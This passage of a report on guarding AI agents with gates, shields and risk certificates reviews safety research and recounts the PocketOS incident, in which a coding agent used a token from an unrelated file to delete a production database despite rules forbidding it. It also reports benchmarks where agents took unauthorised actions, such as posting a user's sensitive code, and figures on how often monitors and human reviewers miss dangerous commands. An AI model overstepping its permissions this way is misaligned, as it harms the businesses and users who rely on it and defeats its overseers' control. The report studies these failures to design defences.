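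The proof also assumes that HALT is always safe. In state C, the queued deletion would still run after a halt, but the recursion would assign halting there zero risk. The company would have to make the queue drop unconfirmed deletions before it could rely on the certificate.

The environment must also respond the same way to every agent. A trading partner who adapts to the agent's identity would break this assumption. The company needs a new certificate if it changes the agent's permissions or tools, even if it keeps the same model.

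The hardest assumption to meet is that the chosen facts capture everything in the transcript that affects what happens next. Baheri and Wei calculate how much small violations raise the limit. If the rest of the history can change the probabilities by a total of η, the limit for a job of T steps rises by at most T × η / 2. For example, if η is 0.02, one percentage point of probability can move from one result to another at each step, so the limit for a ten-step job rises by at most 10 percentage points.

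Baheri and Wei also propose a check for missing facts. For each state-action pair with enough data, it tests whether the results differ according to the state the agent came from. If they do, the facts describing the current state are incomplete. The check found no such difference in any of the 160 pairs tested on the grid or the 15 in the sandbox. When they deleted the fact that records confirmation, it found a difference in four of seven pairs. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (2020) had already proposed a test of the same property for other kinds of decision data.

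The check can refute a set of facts but can't certify it. Suppose the company's facts don't include whether a backup exists, and every deletion in the logs happened to have one. The results would look the same whatever came before, so the check would find nothing wrong, but the first deletion without a backup would be permanent. The check also can't test states that the logged agent never visited, and the harm in the sandbox lay in such states. Looking further back requires much more data. When Baheri and Wei also took the previous action into account, no pair on the grid had enough examples to test.

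An engineer who adds a fact after a failed check should compute the certificate from separate logs. Otherwise, the same data would determine both the states and the evidence about them, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

Finally, the software must read the facts correctly. It can look up whether an agent has a password, but only a fallible detector can judge whether a message contains a trade secret. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues describe a detector that rates two messages as 45% and 25% likely to be sensitive. A gate that checks each message against a 50% threshold would let an agent send both. But the chance that at least one is sensitive is 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they aren't. Their method computes an upper limit on this chance without assuming independence. It still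 needs correct error rates for the detector, and it assumes that an attacker can't change them.

### Predicting the agent or proving that it obeys rules

Baheri and Wei assume the worst about the agent. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, predict its behaviour instead, using a method called runtime probabilistic model checking. They also reduce each situation to yes-or-no facts, but they estimate from recorded runs how often the agent moves from one state to another:

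Risk(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) × Risk(s′)

This formula has no maximum over actions because P already accounts for how the agent tends to act. During a run, the monitor calculates the risk in the current state and steps in if that risk is too high. For example, it can warn a household agent that is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on.

In simulated household tasks, an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, behaved unsafely in 40.6% of runs and completed 59.4% of its tasks. Stopping the agent whenever its predicted chance of staying safe fell below 90% reduced unsafe runs to 2.6%, but also reduced completed tasks to 10.4%. Adding a warning to its prompt instead of stopping it reduced unsafe runs to 14.1% and completed tasks to 47.7%.

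Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned each model from only 30 runs. They calculate that a formal guarantee for the household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. A new language model would also behave differently, so it would need new recordings. Even with the same language model, intervening can change what the agent tries next. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that it may therefore be impossible to tell from logs made without a gate how often a gate will miss violations or block harmless actions. Baheri and Wei's risk limit avoids this problem because it covers every sequence of permitted actions.

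A third approach proves that a gate enforces its rules as written. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) writes the rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. One rule might require that a customer has confirmed a particular exchange. The gate checks this against the company's database and its own record of earlier events, so the model can't satisfy the rule by claiming that the customer agreed. The paper proves that the gate allows a call only if the recorded history satisfies the formal rules.

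In simulated customer-service tasks, agents without the gate made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something, and agents with it made none. When the gate's refusals included explanations, task success was 70.9%, compared with 72.7% without a gate, a difference that chance could explain.

The proof doesn't give a probability of harm, and it doesn't cover a rule that someone forgot to write. A language model acting as judge found violations of the original written policy in 6.5% of runs with the gate and explanations, and in 9.7% of runs without a gate. Some of these were the judge's mistakes, but others involved requirements missing from the formal version.

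Translating a written policy into formal rules is difficult to automate. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which language models preserved the meaning in only about 25% to 34% of translations into a formal planning language. In *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), one model translates a company manual into formal rules while another writes test cases to expose mistakes. A program then turns those rules into a safety game, much as Alshiekh and colleagues did for the water tank. With *MENTOR*, the share of simulated banking tasks that a small Llama model completed correctly in all five attempts rose from 0% to 76%. Anand and colleagues caution that passing the test cases doesn't prove that the translation captured every requirement.

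Some rules can't be enforced by any gate that must decide before an irreversible call. Ray's example is that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate has no way to check whether the confirmation will come. If it allows the payment, the agent may never confirm it, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that would have complied. MENTOR reminds the agent of such duties and refuses to let it finish while any remain open, up to a set number of calls. This makes a forgotten confirmation less likely, but only after the payment has been made.

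## What if harm can be reached from almost anywhere?

Gates, shields and risk certificates help only if an agent does most of its work in states where no single action can lead to irreversible harm, and if someone can tell when it leaves those states. Both conditions can fail for software agents. Lipton and colleagues conceded that every state would be a danger state if any state could follow any other. An agent with wide access to a company's systems is close to that situation.

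### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, which held the live data those firms depend on. The next day, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

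By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a test version of the company's system. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It found the access token it needed in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it also permitted deletions. The agent deleted the production volume with a single request. Railway's system required no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

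Crane says that Cursor's standing instructions and his company's project rules both prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. When he asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, but a wrong guess like this would fit the events.

The volume's backups seemed to have gone too, so PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

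Railway did recover the data. Crane and Railway's chief executive both said this took 30 minutes once they were in contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). Crane had confirmed the recovery by the Monday (Farrant, 2026, *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*), and Tom's Hardware described the data as restored "apparently in full" (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026).

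Railway's version differs from Crane's on two points. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the company keeps off-site disaster backups for every customer, and that the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. He also says Railway already offered narrower tokens, whereas Crane had written that it offered none. He concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious.

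So the deletion was reversible, but only by Railway's staff, and Crane had no way of knowing that. Eleven days earlier, a Railway employee had told another customer, who had deleted the wrong production volume through the same function, that the deletion was immediate and permanent (antjanlaban, 2026, in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*). An operator who can't find out whether a loss is recoverable has to guard against it as if it were permanent. Even a full recovery couldn't undo the disruption to the rental firms that Saturday.

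In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described an agent that had access to a Swedish television show's production server and reportedly deleted a finished season. The backup system had failed, so the editors had to start again from the raw footage. TV4, which had commissioned the show, blamed human error rather than AI.

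PocketOS's agent was in the precursor region throughout its routine task, because it could reach a token that could delete live data. Its staging environment looked like state A in the file-tidying example, where the agent can damage only a copy. The region was large, but the fatal action was fairly easy to recognise. The request named Railway's deletion function, and a gate that checked for that name could have stopped the call. The request identified the volume only by a code, so it did not show that the volume held live data.

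### Harm without a dangerous step

In other cases, even the last action looks ordinary. *Parallax* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a file, writes a file and makes a web request. Each action is harmless alone, but together they can send a secret outside the company. Waghmare and Sufi built their session guard for this reason.

Filters do badly here if they judge a call without enough regard to what preceded it. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, tested open-source guard models, which developers mostly build to detect harmful text. On pairs of runs that differed only in the definition of the tool the agent called, these models did no better than chance. Yet their internal activity contained the information. A simple classifier that read it scored 80.7 out of 100 across six sets of test runs, compared with 62.3 for the best guard model's own verdicts, and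 a refined version reached 86.2. The score reflects both missed hazards and false stops, so even the best detector made a fair number of errors.

*SciTrace* (2026) examines a research agent for biology, chemistry and other sciences. In some runs, an existing monitor had approved every tool call, but a language model judged the run as a whole unsafe. A check that compared each new call with the run so far caught 78.8% of these cases. It often steered the agent towards a harmless version of the task, so refusals rose by only 5.9 percentage points. The figures depend on what GPT-4o, now an old model, considered unsafe.

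Harm can also build up so slowly that no step is decisive. Suppose an assistant answers yes-or-no questions about an anonymous patient in a city of a million people, and each answer halves the number of residents who fit. About 15 people remain after 16 answers, and only one after 20. A gate that checks each answer separately has no basis for stopping any of them, since the twentieth reveals no more than the first. If the gate counts the answers, the operator can set a limit, such as refusing the seventeenth because it would leave fewer than ten people. But the risk to the patient rises with every answer, so the choice of ten is partly arbitrary.

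The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) lists compounding errors across a long workflow as one way agents come to take consequential actions outside their intended scope. An early mistake, such as a wrong entry in a list of customers to remove, may have no effect until a later step uses it, and the agent may carry out that step exactly as instructed.

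### Agents that exceed their authority

A boundary that depends on the agent's own judgement fails if the agent misreads its situation or what its user has allowed. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues measured how often this happens. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions and used them to build 286 tasks in areas such as office work, travel and finance. Each task lists in advance what counts as success and which actions the user has not authorised.

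In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. In the recorded run, the agent used the user's account to post sensitive code on the forum, then reported the correct fix. A test that measured only task success would have counted this as a good result.

Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent scaffolds. The agent did something unauthorised in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. Rates for individual combinations ranged from 10.5%, with GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6%, with GLM 5.3. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.1% against 19.3%).

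Agents did not clearly become more careful when the stakes were higher. In 91 pairs of tasks, the unauthorised action would do direct harm in one version but not in the other. The agents took it in 17.9% of the harmful versions and 20.8% of the harmless ones, a difference that chance could explain. In another 87 pairs, one version contained malicious instructions from a third party and the other an ordinary difficulty, such as a vague request or a tempting shortcut. The agents overstepped in 17.6% of the malicious versions and 23.5% of the ordinary ones, so a safeguard that detects only attacks would miss much of the problem.

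Every task contains some pressure to overstep, so the 19.2% is not a rate for everyday use. It also doesn't measure how an agent would fare behind a gate, since the test environment deliberately left the unauthorised actions open. On the other hand, the count includes only actions the researchers had listed beforehand. Runs lasted at most about five minutes and 35 turns, so the study can't detect harm that builds up over days or across sessions.

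Agents that asked the user something before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't ask. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for model, scaffold, effort and subject area, but they don't claim that asking caused the lower rate. Their simulated user was also always available and was instructed to refuse anything unauthorised, whereas real users approve too readily.

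Some of these failures may come from acting too early. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests whether business agents work out what they are permitted to do. Nearly all of them looked something up before acting, but often not the facts they needed. Where the action was not permitted, agents did harm before gathering enough evidence to decide in 32.8% of runs. For GPT-6 Astra, which usually consulted the policy first, the figure was 7.2%. When they had gathered enough evidence, the four strongest configurations decided correctly at least 97% of the time, while two weaker ones did so 55% to 60% of the time. The agents that looked first may have had easier cases, so these figures don't prove that forcing every agent to look first would work equally well.

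### Putting the history into the state

One reply is to count the history as part of the state, as the session guard does with what the agent has read, so that harm from a sequence of actions can again be treated as harm from a single action. "About to send a message" then becomes two states, and only the one in which the agent has already read confidential data needs strict control.

Information-flow control does this by labeling each piece of data with who may see it. Anything derived from the data inherits the label. In *Flowsh* (2026), the label is a set of permitted readers. If Ana, Ben and Cara may read one file, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. The software lets the agent send the summary only if every recipient is in that set. Tracking disclosures that build up over weeks requires a longer record, and *Rethinking Access Control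 for AI Agents* (2026) mentions a system, GAAP, that keeps a history of disclosures across tasks.

The labels make danger easier to recognise, but they also spread. An agent that has read the payroll may keep the payroll's label for the rest of the session, so the software could stop it from ordering lunch from an outside caterer. This is called label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to test how far a better arrangement of agents can limit it. The simulation, which contains no language model, divides tasks of 20 tool calls among several agents, marks some calls as sources of sensitive data, and counts how many calls introduce a sensitive label or run under one.

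With five agents and four sensitive calls, sending all communication through a central coordinator exposed about 5 percentage points more of the calls to sensitive labels than direct communication did. Dividing the work among more agents reduced the spread, but the number of connections to monitor rises from 10 with five fully connected agents to 190 with 20. Giving the sensitive tools to particular agents also reduced the spread. No arrangement stopped it entirely, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels. Recording the history can therefore make the precursor region recognisable, but that region can cover most of the job.

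More precise labels would shrink it. CaMeL, another system in the survey of access control, separates planning from data processing and tracks how individual values depend on one another, so one sensitive value need not affect everything the agent does. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests graded labels that estimate how much sensitive information an output contains. Precise labels are hard to assign because a language model mixes everything in its context when it writes, and nobody can yet say precisely which inputs shaped a sentence.

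Someone also has to know which parts of the history matter, and Baheri and Wei's check for missing facts can reveal only some omissions.

### Moving the harm further away

Designers can also change what an agent can reach. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its website's 48-hour delay on deletions to those made through its programming interface, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. Abdelwahab writes that the point of no return should be "as far away from a single click as possible". His article also promotes Railway's products, but the principle follows from reachability analysis.

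The PocketOS case shows what each kind of measure changes:

| Measure | Effect on the PocketOS case | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials: a token that can only manage domains | The agent could not have deleted the volume with the token it found | Any other credential within the agent's reach |
| Separate environments: no live credentials where the agent runs tests | Nothing the agent did during the test task could have touched live data | Jobs that have to run on the live system |
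| Delayed deletion: 48 hours to cancel | The request would have led to a state from which PocketOS could recover by itself | Deletions that nobody notices in time |

These measures restore the separation between states that concentrated caution relies on. If the agent can't reach a live credential, the staging environment becomes a real state A, where the agent can experiment without a gate. Narrow credentials remove the action that leads from B to the loss. Delayed deletion adds a recoverable state C between that action and the loss, a state that PocketOS lacked. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, so a 48-hour delay would have given ample time, provided the agent couldn't shorten it.

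A token limited to PocketOS's production environment might still have let the agent delete the volume, since a tool that manages a live service's domains needs access to that service. Crane therefore wants tokens restricted by operation as well as by environment. He also wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself.

Limiting access also gives an agent fewer chances to go wrong. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls in a job, and each call while it holds live credentials has a one-in-100,000 chance of destroying something. If it holds the credentials throughout, the risk is about 1%. If it holds them for only 20 calls, the risk is about 0.02%, and a person or a gate has only 20 calls to examine.

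The equivalent for information is to keep dangerous combinations out of a single session. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties: the agent processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent working without supervision may have at most two of them in one session. To swap one property for another, it can start a new session with an empty context or make a one-way switch within the session. For example, it can research on the open web first, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal files. Any hostile instructions it picked up on the web could not then make it send those files out.

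The rule addresses planted instructions, and Meta warns that it doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. Nothing in Crane's account suggests that the PocketOS agent had read anything hostile. The agent had access to a sensitive system and could change it, and those two of the rule's three properties were enough for the deletion.

Many tasks also limit how far away designers can move the harm. An agent that negotiates with suppliers has to send them messages, and an agent that maintains a live database has to change it. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) argues that safer tool use depends mainly on interfaces that state clearly what a tool can do and how far it can be trusted. For tasks like these, a clear interface can at least separate the few commands that need strict control from the rest, although the agent is still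 one call away from those commands.

### Some caution everywhere

A gate near the harm protects only the states that somebody has identified as dangerous. PocketOS had not identified its test environment as dangerous, because nobody there knew what the token could do. An agent with generally careful habits could still have avoided the loss, even without knowing that a catastrophe was one call away. It could have reported the credential mismatch, declined to use a token from an unrelated file, or checked which environment the volume belonged to.

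Training seems to affect such habits. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the average rate of unauthorised actions ranged from 15.4% to 23.7% across the four models, but only from 18.1% to 19.7% across the three scaffolds. Claude models resisted nearly all of Trajectory Labs' hijacking attempts with no permission checks in place. But even the best combination of model and scaffold in Zhang and colleagues' study took unauthorised actions in a tenth of its runs. The PocketOS agent had explicit instructions to be careful, which is why Crane argues that a system prompt can't be the only layer of safety.

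General caution is therefore most useful as one layer among several. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends adding information labels on top of narrow access rights, and Meta recommends several layers of defence because a user may confirm a warning without reading it. If an agent attempts a disastrous action in one job in 100, and a gate misses one in ten such actions, a disastrous action gets through in one job in 1,000.

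That calculation assumes that the gate catches this agent's mistakes at least as well as it catches dangerous actions in general. But a vague instruction that misleads the agent may also mislead the gate, and the combined rate could then stay close to one in 100. In most of the classifier misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had misread what the user had agreed to, and Anthropic's human testers caught few of the commands that it let through. A second check adds more if it doesn't rely on the same judgement. For example, a token that can't delete anything prevents deletion however the agent, the gate or a tired user interprets the instructions.

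## What does it cost to draw the boundary in the wrong place?

A token that can't delete anything also blocks the deletions that a company wants. Every safeguard has some cost of this kind, so the company has to weigh the harm a safeguard would let through against the work it would hold up. In the file-tidying example, suppose cancellations succeed only half the time. The right rule is then to forbid "delete" in B and leave A free. A guard can depart from this rule in four ways:

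| Error | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Region too small | The guard blocks "delete" in B but not a command that overwrites the live files | Missed hazards |
| Region too large | The guard also restricts work on the copy in A | False stops |
| Region in the wrong place | The guard protects whichever folder has "live" in its name, and someone has swapped the names | Missed hazards and false stops |
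| Region entered too late | The guard acts only in C, when the deletion is already in the queue | A correct alarm with no acceptable action left |

Moving the boundary outward can reduce missed hazards and late alarms, but it usually adds false stops. It does little about swapped folder names, because in that case the guard relies on the wrong fact.

### When is a stop worth its cost?

If an action has probability p of causing harm, letting it run costs p times the cost of the harm on average. Stopping it also costs something, such as a minute of a person's time. Stopping is therefore cheaper if

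p > cost of a stop / cost of the harm

If a stop costs $1 and the harm costs $100,000, the threshold for stopping is a 1 in 100,000 chance of harm. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this is the only threshold that minimises the expected cost, if the probabilities are correct.

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, one of which is harmful. The table compares four policies, assuming that a stopped call never does harm:

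| Policy | Expected cost if the harm costs $100,000 | Expected cost if the harm costs $100 |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | $100,000 | $100 |
| Gate that misses 17% of harmful calls and stops 0.4% of harmless ones | $17,000 + $40 = $17,040 | $17 + $40 = $57 |
| Gate that misses 2% and stops 5% | $2,000 + $500 = $2,500 | $2 + $500 = $502 |
| Stop every call | About $10,000 | About $10,000 |

The lenient gate has the error rates Anthropic measured for auto mode in March 2026. When the harm costs $100,000, this gate is more expensive than stopping every call. A call it lets through still has about a 1 in 59,000 chance of being harmful, which is above the threshold. For a call that passes the strict gate, the chance is about 1 in 475,000. When the harm costs $100, the strict gate is worse than no gate. The two gates cost the same when the harm costs about $3,070.

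The calculation is easy once someone knows the probability, but language models are poor at estimating it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked eight models, all now dated, to predict human decisions such as loan approvals, then to choose between acting on the prediction and passing the decision to a person. On average, the models were right 75% to 80% of the time, but they acted as if they were right 76% to 97% of the time. Their willingness to act also varied widely. GPT-5-mini acted as if an error were about twice as bad as asking a person, and GPT-5-nano as if it were 11 times as bad.

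DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained one small model to calculate the expected cost before choosing. When the prompt stated how accurate its prediction was likely to be, the model chose correctly in all but one borderline case. Without that information, it made up a figure and chose correctly about 84% of the time.

Small errors in the estimated probability of harm matter most when the harm is large. If a check underestimates every risk by a tenth of a percentage point, it lets through actions with a 1 in 1,000 risk. If each harm costs $100,000, each of these actions costs $100 on average, while stopping it would have cost $1.

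### When more prompts make reviewers less careful

The strict gate in the example stops about 500 harmless calls for each harmful one it catches. If a person then decides what to do with the stopped calls, the result depends on how carefully that person reads the prompts when nearly all of them are harmless.

Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of dangerous calls when the lenient gate sends about 40 prompts, but only 60% when the strict gate sends about 500. The lenient gate then costs $25,340 and the strict one $41,700, so the strict gate is no longer the cheaper option. It stays cheaper only if the reviewer still catches at least 77% of the dangerous calls. Both assumed rates are generous, since the professional testers Anthropic hired blocked fewer than one in five dangerous commands even early in a session.

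A gate that refuses calls outright doesn't depend on anyone's attention. But each false stop then costs more than $1, because the agent has to find another way to do the work or abandon it.

### Stops that come too late or do damage themselves

The simple threshold assumes that stopping an action removes its risk. That fails in state C, where a gate that stops everything also stops the cancellation. A more general rule compares the two risks:

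(risk if the action runs − risk if the gate intervenes) × cost of the harm > cost of intervening

SAILR's intervention rule makes the same comparison, with η set to the cost of intervening divided by the cost of the harm. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a simple risk threshold is the best rule only if the benefit of intervening varies consistently with the risk, and that it may not do so over the course of an agent's task.

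In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured how useful an alarm is to a robot. They used simulated robot arms controlled by neural networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. They saved the simulation's state at regular intervals, then returned to each saved state and tried different responses. This showed how late in a run each response could still succeed.

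One of the networks failed in 66 of 481 runs on the main set of tasks. Only 14 of these failures had a saved state from which simply carrying on would probably have succeeded. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the arm paused, let go and drew back, raised this to 34. In the other 32, even a perfectly timed alarm would have helped little with only these two responses available. The point of no return therefore depends on both the state and the available fallback. A guard that overestimates how well its fallback works, as ReGuard does, will place that point too late.

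The arm could also stop and start again. That saves time if the run was going to fail but wastes a good run if the alarm was false. A monitor pays for itself only if its false-stop rate is below a break-even value, which in simplified form is

odds of harm × share of harm caught × saving per catch / cost of a false stop

Under Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' cost model, even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would be worth using only if it raised false alarms in no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of good runs. Completed tasks cost more with a real monitor set to a nominal 5% false-alarm rate than with no intervention at all. The real monitors came out ahead on standard measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons, but no monitor reduced costs in any of the 15 comparisons with never intervening.

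These failures were timeouts, so catching one saved only time. The same formula gives very different limits for the file-tidying agent. If the harm costs $100, the strict gate breaks even at a false-stop rate of about 1%, well below its actual 5%. If the harm costs $100,000, the break-even rate is above 100%, so the gate would be better than no gate even if it stopped every harmless call.

An intervention can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested shields on simulated diabetes patients. A shield with fixed rules often controlled blood sugar worse than using no shield. It responded to high blood sugar with large doses of insulin, which could push the level too low. The shield then recommended a meal, and the level swung back up. A shield that predicted the effects of each action did better in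 most settings.

### When the harm is very large

As the cost of the harm rises, the threshold falls and the guarded region spreads outward. Suppose a check estimates the risks of 10,000 calls. Ten have a risk of 1 in 1,000, another 200 have a risk of 1 in 100,000, another 3,000 a risk of 1 in 10 million, and the remaining 6,790 a risk of 1 in a billion. If a stop costs $1, the threshold rule gives these results:

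| Cost of the harm | Threshold | Calls stopped |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| $1 million | 1 in a million | 210 |
| $100 million | 1 in 100 million | 3,210 |
| $10 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 10,000 |

In the last row, the agent has no freedom left, although most of its calls are about as safe as anything a computer does. If the harm has no upper limit, the threshold is zero, and the rule stops every action that carries any risk.

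The same thing happens with physical distance. In one test in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent crosses slippery ground beside lava. The designer chooses a risk limit of 1% or 0.1%, which determines how far the shield keeps the agent from the lava.

Nobody can measure such small probabilities directly. To show with 95% confidence that a type of call causes harm less than once in 100,000 times, a company would need about 300,000 logged calls with no harm. For 1 in 10 billion, it would need about 30 billion. The company also can't treat harm as impossible because it hasn't been observed. In Baheri and Wei's sandbox, the shield that did so certified zero risk and then failed against an adversary every time.

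The harm is also hard to price. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) describes a gate that lets an agent proceed only if (1) the expected loss is no greater than the cost of holding back and (2) the probability of a loss above a given size is within a separate limit. If a company valued its database at only $1,000, the first test alone would accept a risk of up to 1 in 1,000 of losing it to avoid a stop that costs $1. With the probability limit set at 1 in 100,000, the gate would still block a risk that high.

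Some guarantees also fail when the harm is very large. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) examines methods that learn a safety limit with a safe action available as a fallback. Proofs that these methods never violate the limit generally assume that one step can do only bounded harm and that the fallback stays within the limit by a known margin. The first assumption is hard to justify for a loss that ends a business.

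Reducing the harm gives the agent more freedom than improving the gate can. A backup that reduces a loss from $100,000 to $100 raises the threshold from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100.

### Errors that cost nothing

A boundary can be wrong in many places without affecting what the agent does. In *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) worked out where it has to be right. They consider an agent with a given policy and a constraint, which is a set of permitted actions for each state. If the policy selects an action outside that set, the agent takes the closest permitted action.

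Suppose a driver wants to take a bend at 60 km/h, but any speed above 50 ends in a crash. The best safe speed is 50, which is 10 km/h below the driver's preference. The critical set consists of the unsafe actions that are at least as close to the preferred action as the best safe action is. Here it contains every speed above 50, up to and including 70.

Their theorem applies to constraints that permit the best safe actions. Such a constraint makes the agent act as if it knew the true boundary if and only if the constraint excludes the whole critical set. A rule that permitted only 50 and everything from 71 up would therefore work for this driver. It wrongly forbids 40 and wrongly permits 100, but the driver would choose 50 over either.

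A software agent's rules therefore have to be most accurate around the dangerous actions it is likely to choose, such as deleting old files that are still in use to free up space. Missing a hazard or blocking a safe command does no harm if the agent would never take that action anyway.

Massiani and colleagues tested the idea on a simple simulated hovering craft with one state variable and one control. The learner started with a cautious estimate of which actions were safe. It followed the policy it was given as closely as the estimate allowed and updated the estimate after each result. Over 20 short episodes, it collected 196 samples and failed four times. Its final estimate was 43% smaller than the true set of safe actions. Yet its actions differed from the best safe ones by only 2% of the control range on average, and by 10% at most. It stayed safe in nearly every state where that was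 possible.

This result is limited because the critical set changes with the policy. If the driver's replacement prefers 90 km/h, the same rule lets the new driver crash. When Massiani and colleagues replaced the fixed policy with random actions, every unsafe action available in a safe state became critical, and the learner had to find nearly the whole true boundary. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) defines the critical set in this broader way, whatever the policy. A company needs the broader definition if it expects to change its language model, or if an attacker can plant instructions, which can change what the agent prefers in the middle of a job.

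The other limit is that the learner found out which tempting actions were unsafe partly by taking them, which led to the four failures. Such failures are acceptable in a simulation or on a copy of the files, but even one would be unacceptable on a company's only live database.

### What excessive caution costs

A correctly drawn boundary need not reduce an agent's performance in the long run. Hsu and colleagues showed this for the least restrictive shield. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that it also holds for an agent that learns its task behind such a shield, provided its learning algorithm finds the best policy available there. The agent doesn't need to be told that the shield exists.

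Oh and colleagues also trained simulated cars with two approximate filters. One simulated its fallback before each action and checked that the car could still come to a stop. It allowed no violations in five runs on each of two tasks, and cars trained with it performed as well as or better than cars trained without a filter. The other filter used a learned estimate of safety and allowed some violations, but fewer than the methods without a filter.

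When the boundary is too cautious, the losses can be large. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests shields that learn the probabilities of different outcomes while the agent is training. In one environment, the agent earns rewards by visiting points near a gravity well that can drag it in. The further ahead the shield looks, the more danger it finds and the more it forbids:

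| Steps the shield looks ahead | Average reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% |

As the shield gets stricter, each further reduction in unsafe episodes lowers reward by more. Going from 6 steps to 50 lowers reward by about 0.15 points for each percentage point of unsafe episodes avoided, while going from 100 to 200 lowers it by about 2.8 points.

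In another environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one. With a shield look-ahead of up to 75 steps, the agent took the risky road, and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe. With 100 steps or more, it took the safe road, and no episodes were unsafe. Across this range, increasing the look-ahead did not improve safety until it was long enough to change the agent's choice of road.

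A method can also reduce violations at the expense of completing the task. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) reports that one existing method cut the cost of safety violations by 88% in a simulated task, but its reward fell to −14.12 and it never solved the task.

Excessive caution is also hard to correct because an agent that obeys an overcautious shield never finds out that a forbidden action was harmless, whereas a missed hazard eventually causes visible harm. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) notes that a cautious explorer can't discover safe behaviour if the only way to reach it is possibly unsafe. In the gravity environment, agents that had to obey the shield even while exploring missed better routes. The agent was therefore usually allowed to ignore the learning shields on the 5%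 of steps when it explored at random. That risk is reasonable in a simulation, but not where a single wrong step can cause irreversible harm.

An agent can explore too much even where mistakes do little harm. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), an agent with too little optimism failed to expand its safe region, while one with too much spent its time exploring instead of earning rewards. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues found a similar trade-off in the threshold at which their agent switched to its safety policy. High thresholds let it explore more of the environment but made it far less safe.

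### Wider margins where less is known

If nobody knows exactly where the boundary lies, a designer can add a safety margin. Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, measured how much this hurt the performance of a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target close to obstacles. A neural network estimated the highest speed from which the arm could still stop safely. With a margin of 30%, the controller treated 70% of that speed as the limit.

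With margins above 30%, their most reliable controller failed in less than 2% of tasks. The controllers that used the learned limit performed about 15% worse than the best possible movement with a small margin and about 18% worse with a large one. A controller whose every plan had to end at a standstill never failed but performed more than 30% worse, so removing the last few failures reduced performance much more than moderate caution did.

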